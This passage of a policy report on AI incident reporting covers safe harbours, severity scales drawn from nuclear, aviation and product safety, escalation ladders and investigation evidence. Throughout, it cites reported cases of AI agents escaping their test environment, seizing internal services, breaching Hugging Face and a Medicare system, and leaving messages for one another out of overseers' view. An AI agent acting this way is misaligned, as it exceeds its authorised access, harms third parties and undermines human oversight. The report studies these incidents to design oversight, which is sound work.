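Aviation shows that a system can protect names and still publish lessons. Anyone can search NASA's database, and people have done so more than 420,000 times since 2006. The FAA protects the report but not the facts behind it, which investigators can still obtain from other sources. An AI safe harbour could work in the same way. A court could still order a developer to produce its logs, but a plaintiff could not use the engineers' frank analysis of them. The company should still have a duty to warn affected people, and should not delay the warning while it seeks protection.

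This arrangement fails if the logs no longer exist. Wei and Heim warn that companies that expect litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. GovAI therefore wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and a law could limit the safe harbour to developers that preserve this data.

### Separate channels and penalties for silence

Separate channels for learning and enforcement partly answer the objection about negligence, because the protected channel would take only near misses and concerns from individual staff. In the United States, NIST could take on NASA's role, since it sets standards and does not regulate AI companies, but the law would have to bar it from sharing names with enforcement agencies.

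GovAI's proposals complicate this division because they would make near misses reportable by law as well. The FAA's programme for companies does not cover failures they already have to report, so copying its terms would leave those near misses unprotected. The European aviation rule avoids this problem by protecting both compulsory and voluntary reports.

Protection also works better when staying silent about an incident is expensive. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company R in lawsuits and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a probability p that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it loses L in the same ways and pays a fine F. A company that cares only about money will report when R < p(L + F).

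If R is $5 million, L is $10 million and p is 25%, a fine of $1 million makes the expected cost of silence $2.75 million. This is less than R, so the company doesn't report. A fine of $15 million raises the expected cost of silence to $6.25 million, so the company reports. It would also report with the smaller fine if a safe harbour cut R to $2.5 million. These figures are invented, but they show why reporting depends mainly on a safe harbour when fines are small and discovery is unlikely.

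False reports need their own penalty. Kolt and colleagues propose sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would cover cases like Cruise's incomplete crash reports. Punishing every error would discourage early notices. A better rule would punish a company that learns its report was wrong and doesn't correct it. The duty to correct would cover statements like OpenAI's assurance about the Medicare credentials, which was wrong.

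Whistleblowers make it more likely that an incident will be discovered. OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of the German wiki only after employees had spoken to Reuters. Extending California's whistleblower protection to every employee and contractor who works with frontier models would make it riskier for a company to stay silent about an incident, and would cost the state much less than inspecting the company's logs.

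## Grading how serious an incident is, on a scale that agencies share

The body that receives a report has to decide how serious the event is. If agencies use different methods, one may treat an event as urgent while another files it as routine. The Hugging Face breach, for example, fits the federal definition of a control incident, but California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

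The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, has proposed another scale. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) sets out two tiers for potential harm (hazard and serious hazard) and three for actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster). The monitor's entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, lists its severity as "AI incident", on the grounds that the agents disrupted critical infrastructure. AI software generated that reasoning, and it would be hard to defend under the EU's draft guidance, which requires the disruption to be irreversible.

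Sidhu and colleagues note that without a standard scheme, it is hard to compare how companies and countries classify AI incidents. Even the proposed report forms measure severity differently. CSET's form, for example, includes how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and product-safety inspectors each settled on a shared method long ago.

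### The nuclear event scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency convened experts in 1990 to develop the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. Its designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. The levels in the table come from *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009).

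| Level | Name | Example or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | The highest level for a near miss |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only |
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |

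To rate an event, officials apply three criteria and take the highest level that any of them gives:

1. **Effects on people and the environment.** For large releases, officials estimate how much radioactive material escaped and convert it into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. For smaller events, they use the doses people received and the number of people exposed.
2. **Damage to barriers inside a major facility.** A reactor core that melts but stays within its containment counts here.
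3. **Loss of safeguards.** Officials compare the safeguards that failed with those that remained. They can add a level if several failures had a common cause, or if procedures or the safety culture were poor.

A near miss can be rated Level 3 only if it could have led to an accident at Level 5 or above had every safeguard failed.

Officials rate large nuclear accidents by how much radioactive material is released, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a disaster. An AI scale could likewise grade a theft of model weights by what the thieves took, before anyone is harmed.

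However, AI agencies could not copy the whole scale. The IAEA excludes malicious acts from it and warns against using it to choose an emergency response or to compare the safety of companies or countries.

### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A week later the Japanese regulator provisionally rated the accident at Level 5 (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). On 12 April it raised the rating to Level 7.

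The regulator had by then estimated the release at the equivalent of 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, according to the industry ministry (METI) statement *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. The estimate for Chernobyl was 5.2 million, about 14 times as much, but the scale has no level above 7 to show the difference.

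The regulator had given three reactors separate Level 5 ratings, but NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* reports that the new rating treated them as one event. If one faulty model caused trouble at hundreds of customers, an AI agency would also have to choose whether to rate the cases separately or as one event.

Denis Flory, a senior IAEA official, said that INES had not played its part as a communications tool during the Fukushima-Daiichi accident (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). One reason is that officials usually base a provisional rating on what has already happened, so it tends to start too low while an accident is developing.

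IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) examines what officials could honestly have said in the first days of the Fukushima accident. The loss of cooling alone justified Level 3. Nobody knew whether the cores had melted, which could have raised the rating to up to Level 5, or how much radioactive material had escaped, which could have raised it to up to Level 7. The correct rating was therefore "between Levels 3 and 7". The IAEA now advises officials in that position to announce "at least Level 3", explain what they do not yet know, and avoid revising the rating with every new piece of information.

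OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach in this form, as "at least" unauthorised access, with the question of credentials still open.

### The European aviation method

European aviation authorities have used a common risk classification scheme since January 2021. It scores the risk that an event posed and disregards the actual outcome, according to a summary of the European Commission's *Regulation 2021/2082 Arrangements for Implementation of ERCS* (2021). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the steps:

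1. Assessors identify the worst accident that the event was likely to become and determine how severe it would have been.
2. They work out how close the event came to that accident, by going through the safety barriers and judging how effective each one was.
3. They look up the two values in a matrix, which gives the score.

Suppose two full airliners miss each other on a runway by a few metres because one pilot happens to look up. Nobody is hurt, but the worst likely outcome was a collision that killed hundreds, and almost every safety barrier failed. A scale that counts both of these factors would score the event very high, whereas a rule like the one in INES would cap it below the level of an accident.

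The method depends on knowing how much damage each type of incident tends to do, and AI agencies mostly lack that knowledge. Aviation has a long record of what each of a few accident types does to an aircraft of a given size. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens when an AI agent escapes from a test environment.

The scheme's approach to converting scores would transfer more easily to AI. Its implementing rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021), include procedures for converting scores from two older aviation tools. Medical, financial and cybersecurity regulators could likewise keep their own scales for AI incidents and agree on a conversion table.

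### The EU product-safety method

Product-safety inspectors grade a product by the harm it may still do. Under the European Commission's *EU General Risk Assessment Methodology*, they describe a scenario in which the product injures someone, determine how severe the injury would be and how likely the scenario is, and combine the two into a risk level. They then consider how uncertain the result is. Since late 2024, a newer regulation has set the criteria for consumer products.

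Assessors have considerable freedom in choosing the scenario, and a small change to it can alter the result. In *Safety Gate*, the German federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA) calls the assessment subjective even with official guidelines and recommends documenting it well.

### Severity scales for AI

The most developed severity scale for AI incidents is in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates every entry in the AI Incident Database. A language model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, including physical, psychological and financial, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

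A closely related scale shows how hard it is to equate different kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated AI risks on five levels. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or a loss of $1 million. "Catastrophic" harm starts above a million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The dollar loss treated as equivalent to one death therefore falls at least tenfold between the two levels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they place at the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

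### Why counting incidents is not enough

A severity scale grades one event at a time. Agencies also need to know whether a type of harm is getting worse, and the number of reports is a poor guide to that. Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each:

- Analysts define incidents differently, so their totals do not match. Each analysis should start from a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period.
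- Wider use alone can raise a count. Analysts should estimate harm and exposure separately.
- Missing data can look like an absence of harm. Analysts should state how good their evidence is, and give no answer if the plausible range spans more than a hundredfold.
- Reporting bias distorts absolute numbers. Trends are more reliable, because a steady bias cancels out.

They tested the approach on US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They estimate 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which a failure could occur rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

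The framework labels this trend "mitigating", even though the total harm grew by two-thirds. The other labels are "escalating", "concentrating" (fewer people exposed but worse outcomes for them) and "receding". The result is tentative because it relies on extending OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot company, and the model behind the framework gives "mitigating" a probability of only 59%. It is still far more informative than the AI Incident Database's count, which rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because two entries each covered many cases.

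### Whether graders agree

A shared scale helps only if different people using it reach similar grades. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and rated ten types of harm for each. Their agreement on severity, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is usually labelled "fair" (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their agreement on how the EU AI Act would classify the risk was higher, at 0.56.

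Ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the reports were incomplete. Other tests show somewhat better agreement on simpler judgements. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), researchers coded 1,331 incidents involving children. They reached acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on which cases to flag as the worst, so severity seems harder to agree on than type.

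MIT also compared eight language models with the grades the two reviewers settled on after discussion. Several models agreed with those grades at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This makes models useful for sorting thousands of reports, but the reviewers' own agreement was low, at 0.31. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Better instructions raised one model to the reviewers' level of agreement, but the team tested those instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them.

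Officials who grade nuclear incidents have a long manual of worked examples, and each participating country has a designated officer for the severity scale. People who grade AI incidents have neither, so training them on shared examples may considerably improve their agreement.

### An invented case: the hospital dosing tool

The following case is invented. An AI tool checks drug doses in 400 hospitals that each place 1,000 orders a day. Pharmacists review 600,000 past orders and find three in which the tool approved a dose that could have killed the patient. In all three, a nurse noticed the error before giving the drug.

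The estimated error rate is 3 in 600,000, or 1 in 200,000. The hospitals together place 400,000 orders a day, so the tool probably makes about two such errors a day nationwide.

Three errors is a small count, and chance alone could have produced more or fewer. If errors occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in a sample follows a Poisson distribution. A count of three is then consistent, at the 95% level, with a true average between 0.62 and 8.77 errors per 600,000 orders. At 400,000 orders a day, that is about 0.4 to 5.8 errors a day.

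The real uncertainty is larger. All the hospitals use the same software, so a single fault could cause several errors with the same drug, and the assumption that errors are independent would then be wrong. Reviewers may also have missed some errors, which would make the true rate higher.

An agency could grade the harm on the World Health Organization's five-class scale for patients: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applied this scale to harm that bad AI advice could cause. The table compares the scale with rough adaptations of the three established methods.

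| Method | Reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Patient harm so far | Nurses stopped all three errors | None |
| Potential patient harm | The doses could have killed | Death |
| Nuclear approach | Safeguards failed, but nobody was harmed | No higher than 3 of 7 |
| Aviation approach | The worst likely outcome is death, and one barrier was left | High |
| Product-safety approach | Death, with a probability that depends on the unit chosen | Low or high |

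The product-safety grade is ambiguous because it depends on the unit used to measure risk. A risk of 1 in 200,000 per order sounds negligible, but each hospital can expect almost two errors a year. An agency therefore has to choose the unit before grading. For a tool in constant use, the risk per hospital or for the whole country is more informative than the risk per order.

The harm so far is reassuring only if nurses almost always catch the errors, and three catches are weak evidence of that. Even if nurses missed 63% of such errors, they would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. At two errors a day, that miss rate would mean a dangerous dose reached a patient more than once a day. The grade for potential harm is therefore the better guide to how quickly someone should investigate the tool. The decision to suspend the tool also depends on how many errors staff would make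 without it.

### Harms with no agreed unit

Violations of rights have no natural unit of measurement, unlike deaths and financial losses. If a benefits system wrongly rejects members of an ethnic group, an agency can count the rejections and the lost payments, but neither figure measures the discrimination itself. There is also no accepted rule for how many injuries are as serious as 10,000 discriminatory rejections. Scales deal with this by describing each level in words, which leaves much of the decision to the grader. An agency could instead grade such cases by how many people were affected and whether the decisions can be reversed, without converting the harm into another kind.

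Diffuse harms are even harder to grade. The MIT scale rates single incidents, so it does not capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms that are too widespread or too private to appear in incident reports. An agency would need a different form for these harms because it would be grading a trend.

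Signs of a dangerous capability may involve no harm, so an INES-style cap would keep them all in the lower half of the scale. The aviation approach has the opposite problem, because the worst outcome of an agent's escape is so uncertain. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Graders with those views might put almost every warning sign in the top class of severity, leaving only the second question, how close the event came, to distinguish between cases.

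*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* suggests requiring developers to write a structured argument, before releasing a frontier model, that the model does not threaten national security, and to report any later event that weakens a claim in it. An agency could grade the event by how much of the argument still holds. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, the internet access that staff noticed in late May would have disproved that claim.

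The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would need to be extended to internal models, like the one that did most of the damage. Developers would also have a reason to write claims too vague for any event to clearly contradict, unless an agency reviewed the claims beforehand.

### One number or several

A single number is quick to communicate, and people without technical training can use it. More than 60 countries take part in INES, the nuclear event scale, and a minister who hears "Level 2" knows at once that the event is far less serious than Chernobyl. Fixed levels also let agencies agree in advance on what actions each level triggers.

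But a single severity level shows only where an incident ranks, so an agency that averages levels, or counts two incidents at Level 2 as equal to one at Level 4, produces meaningless figures. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that graders may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) also treats the MIT ratings as showing only an order.

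A single grade also hides the most important distinction in the dosing case, that the tool has caused no harm so far but could cause deaths. Averaging the grades for actual and potential harm would produce a moderate grade that describes neither. Using the higher grade, as INES does with its three criteria, is safer, but it would put the dosing tool in the same class as one that had already killed a patient.

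An agency could avoid this with little extra work by grading harm so far and potential harm separately. It could give each grade as a range where the facts are unclear, and record the type of harm and the number of people exposed. Staff could use the higher grade to decide how quickly to act, and the public could see both. If two graders disagree, the agency could use the more severe grade until it knows more. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used the more severe grade when two clinicians differed. That rule would push grades upwards over time, so the agency would also have to lower them when the evidence allowed. For the dosing tool, the entry would read: harm so far, none known; potential harm, death; about two errors a day, with a range of 0.4 to 5.8; 400 hospitals exposed.

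## Escalating a case: triggers, time limits and who takes charge

The person who grades the hospital dosing tool will rarely have the authority to restrict it in 400 hospitals, so the case has to move to people who do. A good system sets the conditions for escalation in advance. Otherwise, a case moves up only when somebody decides to bother a superior. In the Medicare breach, about nine days passed between OpenAI's email to Services Australia and the prime minister's office learning of it.

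### How a nuclear plant declares an emergency

US nuclear plants have used fixed triggers for more than four decades. Their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls these triggers "emergency action levels" and first issued guidance on them in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Its *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines an emergency action level as a predetermined, site-specific, observable threshold for a plant condition. A plant that crosses the threshold enters one of four emergency classes.

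The table follows one fault, the loss of electric power, through all four emergency classes. The triggers come from one operator's chart, described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*. The consequences come from the NRC's *Emergency Classification*.

| Class | Trigger | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Essential circuits lose grid power for more than 15 minutes | Operating staff stand ready |
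| Alert | Only one backup source remains | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | The last backup fails too | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff report to their posts |
| General Emergency | The plant goes without any power for a prolonged period | Authorities start protective actions planned in advance |

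A plant can meet any of these triggers without a radiation leak. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, writes the detailed guidance on triggers. A draft of the latest edition, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, explains that long power failures contribute heavily to the risk of core damage. A running plant that loses all its AC power for more than 15 minutes is therefore in the second-highest class.

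The time limits are short. They come mainly from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* and a training manual, the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*:

1. Readings in the control room cross a threshold. The shift manager has 15 minutes to choose the class and declare the emergency.
2. The plant notifies the state and county within 15 minutes of the declaration.
3. It notifies the NRC as soon as possible, and within an hour at most.
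4. In a General Emergency, it must also tell the state or local government within 15 minutes who should shelter or evacuate, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response*.
5. State and local officials decide what the public should do. In the most urgent cases, their warning system should reach people within about ten miles in roughly 15 more minutes.

In the worst case, people near the plant could therefore hear a warning about 45 minutes after the first bad reading.

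The shift manager makes the first declaration without asking the company's executives or the NRC for permission. Only the control room can see the readings at once, and every call for approval would use up time that the county needs for an evacuation. More senior people take over afterwards. A support centre at the plant takes over later classifications once it is fully staffed. The NRC has three response modes of its own, and its chairman leads only in the highest.

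Nuclear plants set their triggers in advance partly because the operators who first use them may be busy with other critical tasks and have little help (NEI 2012). Each plant agrees on its initial triggers with state and local governments, gets the NRC's approval for them, and reviews them with those governments every year. County officials therefore don't have to argue about what a pressure reading means when they get a call.

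NEI's guidance also settles several questions that an AI agency would face:

- If an event meets the triggers for two classes, the plant declares the higher one. It does not have to climb through the lower ones first.
- If a threshold is about to be crossed, the plant declares as if it already had been.
- A brief event still counts if it ends before anyone has classified it.
- Planned work that goes as planned does not count, even if it crosses a threshold.
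- Managers can declare an emergency on their own judgement if no specific trigger fits.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. Reactor operators have calibrated instruments for well-understood dangers, while AI developers mostly have logs and imperfect monitors. Reactor operators also have a strong reason to obey the rules, because they need a licence and the NRC can shut down a plant if its emergency preparations are inadequate, whereas AI developers don't need a comparable licence.

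The nuclear rules may also become looser. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed letting all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning, which scales preparations to each plant's risks. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the plan would allow more flexibility in exercises and public warning systems, and that the NRC hopes to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The proposal would keep the basic requirement that plants can protect the public.

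### Sharing command among agencies

A nuclear emergency has one plant at its centre. A cyberattack can involve many victims, several agencies and an unknown attacker, so the US government divides the work in advance. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision of a plan from 2016, names a leader for each part:

| Task | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Helping victims protect their systems | CISA |
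| Investigating and pursuing the attacker | The Justice Department and the FBI |
| Intelligence | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| The victim's own recovery | The victim, if it is a private company |

A severity scale determines how many of these arrangements the government uses. Agencies may use some of them at Level 2 and typically use all of them from Level 3, the point at which an incident is "significant". This means it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health.

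The plan separates operations from policy. The agencies leading the response coordinate it through one group, which passes disputes it cannot settle to a second group in the Executive Office of the President. The second group can send options to more senior officials. An FBI agent and a CISA engineer can therefore start work without waiting for the White House to choose a policy.

An AI incident would fit this plan awkwardly. In the Hugging Face breach, CISA could have helped the victim, but OpenAI, the only organisation that could switch the agents off, was neither a victim in the usual sense nor a deliberate attacker. A version for AI incidents would need a fifth task, controlling the system that caused the incident, with a named official to deal with the developer.

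### What exists for AI

In the EU, a scientific panel of independent experts can start an escalation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern. After informing the board that represents the member states, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter.

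The main advantage of this route is that it does not depend on the developer reporting anything. But Article 90 sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond, and nothing happens automatically if the Office does not. "Reason to suspect" is also a matter of judgement, so a divided panel could debate a case while the harm continued.

California's 24-hour duty is closer to the nuclear model, because it has a trigger (an imminent risk of death or serious injury) and a time limit. The developer must tell whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police or a public safety agency. That can bring in people able to act locally, but the company has to work out whom to call while the emergency is under way. The state's emergency office and attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor or the federal government, but the law does not say when they must.

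The most senior federal body is the White House Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in early October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 15 October, the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering the control of models among other subjects, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

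The Force has demanded "immediate" disclosure, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". This demand is harder to enforce than a limit in hours, because a company that waited three days could argue that it had needed them to confirm the facts. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force, is the Pentagon official designing the reporting process, which should give early warning of jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards) as well as breaches and hacks. On 3 November, Hoefer described the government as still building the system for incident reports. In the meantime, companies can use the narrower channel in the voluntary federal guidance.

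In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Alejandro Ortega sets out a fuller system, limited to extreme threats to national security. After the developer's 24-hour notice and any emergency containment, a government agency could obtain documents and extensive access to the model to find the cause. It could then require all relevant developers, not only the one that reported, to strengthen their safety and security procedures. This last power suits AI because several companies may have the same weakness.

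Ortega justifies each component by pointing to similar existing US rules in other high-risk sectors. These precedents are good evidence that governments can run such a system, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI. The 24-hour limit is also long compared with the nuclear one, and OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

### A specimen ladder

The table below gives an example escalation ladder for a national agency that receives AI incident reports. Its numbers are starting points for discussion. A duty officer checks every new report against the triggers within one hour and declares the highest level for which the report meets any trigger. If the officer has not opened the report by then, a second officer gets a phone call. The time limits in the table run from the declaration.

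| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | A listed event without known outside effects, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test | Duty officer | 24 hours | The case goes to the head of the incident team |
| 2. Alert | An AI system has entered or changed another organisation's systems, or the same fault has appeared at two organisations | Head of the incident team | 12 hours | A standard warning goes to every organisation named in the report, and the case goes to the head of the agency |
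| 3. Emergency | A continuing fault could kill and is likely to recur within a week, or someone has stolen a frontier model's weights | Head of the agency, or a named deputy | 6 hours | A temporary restriction, drafted in advance, takes effect for 72 hours |
| 4. National emergency | People are dying or a critical service has failed, and the developer cannot stop the system | A named minister, or a named substitute | 1 hour | The head of the agency takes charge, with all the agency's existing powers |

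The developer could also declare a level, as a nuclear plant does, and the agency could raise it. Neither would need the other's consent, because the developer usually has the first evidence but may also have the most to lose from a declaration. The Level 3 default works only if the law already lets the agency issue such an order.

On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, which would have been at least a Level 1 case. The duty officer would have had a day to ask whether the agents could reach the internet again, and OpenAI did not resume its tests until two days later. The Medicare email would have gone straight to Level 2 because the agent had already entered a government system. Counting the first hour, somebody would have had to decide within 13 hours of the email's arrival.

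### The dosing tool on the ladder

Suppose the developer of the invented dosing tool reports the three errors to the agency at nine in the morning. Nobody has died, but the fault is continuing and the doses could have killed. Even at the low end of the estimate, 0.4 errors a day, there would be almost three a week. The duty officer therefore declares Level 3 by ten, and the head of the agency has until four in the afternoon to decide.

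The number of errors made during a delay is the error rate multiplied by the length of the delay. A system that makes two dangerous approvals a day could make 30 before a 15-day reporting limit like California's runs out.

| Delay before anyone acts | Expected dangerous approvals | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.7 |
| 1 day | 2 | 0.4 to 5.8 |
| 3 days | 6 | 1.2 to 17 |
| 15 days | 30 | 6 to 87 |

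These are approvals of doses that could kill, not deaths. If nurses missed one in ten, about three patients would receive such a dose during the 15 days. The miss rate is the same in every row, so acting within seven hours would prevent about 98% of the expected harm of a 15-day delay, whatever the rate is.

A default restriction that switched the tool off in 400 hospitals could do more harm than leaving it on, because the tool presumably catches some errors that people make. A safer default would keep the tool running and require a pharmacist to confirm each order it approves. At 30 seconds an order, checking 1,000 orders a day would take each hospital a little over eight hours, or about one extra shift. If all three errors involved the same drug, pharmacists could check only orders for that drug. Hospitals could manage the extra work for 72 hours while the agency finds out more, and the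 agency could lower the level once the developer had fixed the fault.

### How a ladder fails

Too many alarms can make people stop responding to them. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a year, of which ten are real emergencies. A trigger that catches nine of the ten but also fires on 1% of the other reports produces about 100 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms are real. An agency head woken by two false alarms a week will soon start to assume that the next one is false too. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make almost half the alarms real. Nuclear plants reduce this problem by tying triggers to the most significant alarms. The NRC handles the vast majority of events reported to it outside its emergency programme.

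An AI agency would not know at first how often its triggers raised false alarms. It could test the triggers on past reports before using them, and revise them every year. But raising a threshold merely because staff are tired would be dangerous, because the agency's figures would not show the cases it missed.

The opposite failure is reluctance to declare. A declaration is embarrassing and expensive, and the problem might go away. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore bars plants from treating the 15 minutes as a "grace period" to repair the fault and avoid declaring. AI developers have the same temptation and can often repair faults faster than plants can. Under the nuclear approach, OpenAI would still have had to declare even though it repaired its internal service in July.

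Officials will declare an emergency more readily if they can reverse the decision without disgrace. NEI's guidance includes procedures for lowering or ending an emergency once the conditions have passed. But false declarations can do harm, and NEI notes that people can be hurt during an evacuation. The lower levels of an escalation ladder for AI incidents should therefore trigger actions that cause little disruption, such as a telephone call or a warning, and leave more disruptive actions to the higher levels.

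An escalation ladder also fails if nobody is on duty. OpenAI's email about Medicare went unread for more than 35 hours, and verification then waited until the weekend was over. Nuclear operators must show that the staff who carry out the emergency plan on each shift have no other duties that would keep them from doing so in time. An AI agency could test itself by sending in a realistic report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response. Defaults help when a decision-maker can't be reached, but a reliable person or system still has to start the time limit.

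Political capture is most likely at the highest level of escalation, where decisions affect whole companies. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said its purpose was to ensure "that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Officials with that goal may hesitate to restrict a leading American developer, or may be quicker to restrict one that has fallen out of favour. There is no public evidence that the Force has done either.

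Elected leaders should have some role, because a national emergency involves choices about the economy and public safety for which they should answer. In a nuclear emergency, state and local governments decide whether to evacuate, but they cannot stop the plant's operator from declaring the emergency. An AI law could likewise let the minister add measures at Level 4 but not prevent a declaration at any level. To lift a Level 3 restriction early, the minister would have to give written reasons, which the agency would publish within a fixed number of days.

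## Investigating the cause: evidence, access and independence

An emergency restriction can stop an AI system from doing more harm, but it does not show why the harm happened. OpenAI repaired its internal service in July 2026 without having worked out what the agents were trying to do, and they were soon back on the internet.

### The evidence an investigator needs

The table lists the main evidence for a case involving an AI agent. Most of it comes from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, but the last row is an addition.

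| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A timed log of everything the agent received and did, including its written reasoning | What happened, and whether planted instructions set it off |
| The developer's and user's instructions | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
| The agent's tools, accounts and permissions | How it reached the system it harmed, and whether it needed that access |
| The exact model version and a record of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault, and who else is using that version |
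| The safeguards in force | Which ones failed, and which ones somebody had switched off |
| The company's alerts, messages and decisions | Who knew about the warning signs, and why they carried on |

Investigators may also want to recreate the event, which requires the same model, settings and surrounding software. Because a model's output can vary between runs, they would need to repeat the test many times to estimate how often the failure occurs.

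Some of this evidence disappears quickly. In 2025, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. It still had the records of that research run, but a customer's agent logs would have been deleted by then under a 30-day limit.

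Aviation has had the same problem. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so investigators had no recording of the event.

Keeping every log forever would be expensive and put users' privacy at risk. The framework recommends a default storage period that companies extend when a case needs investigation. Companies could keep logs longer from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

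Repairs can destroy evidence too. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the damaged service with a fresh copy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that this erased the messages agents had left there for one another. The investigators saw only one transcript (the record of a single agent's run) from before that date.

The US rule 49 CFR 830.10 requires an aircraft operator that has to report an accident or incident to preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take custody or release them. The operator may move wreckage only for reasons such as rescuing people or protecting the public. An AI law could attach the same duty to every event it makes reportable, so that a developer would have to copy an affected system before rebuilding it. The developer would still stop the AI agents involved before making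 the copy.

### How causes combine

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors are choices in training and design that stay the same wherever people use the agent. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information in a particular case. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely, and these errors lead to the incident.

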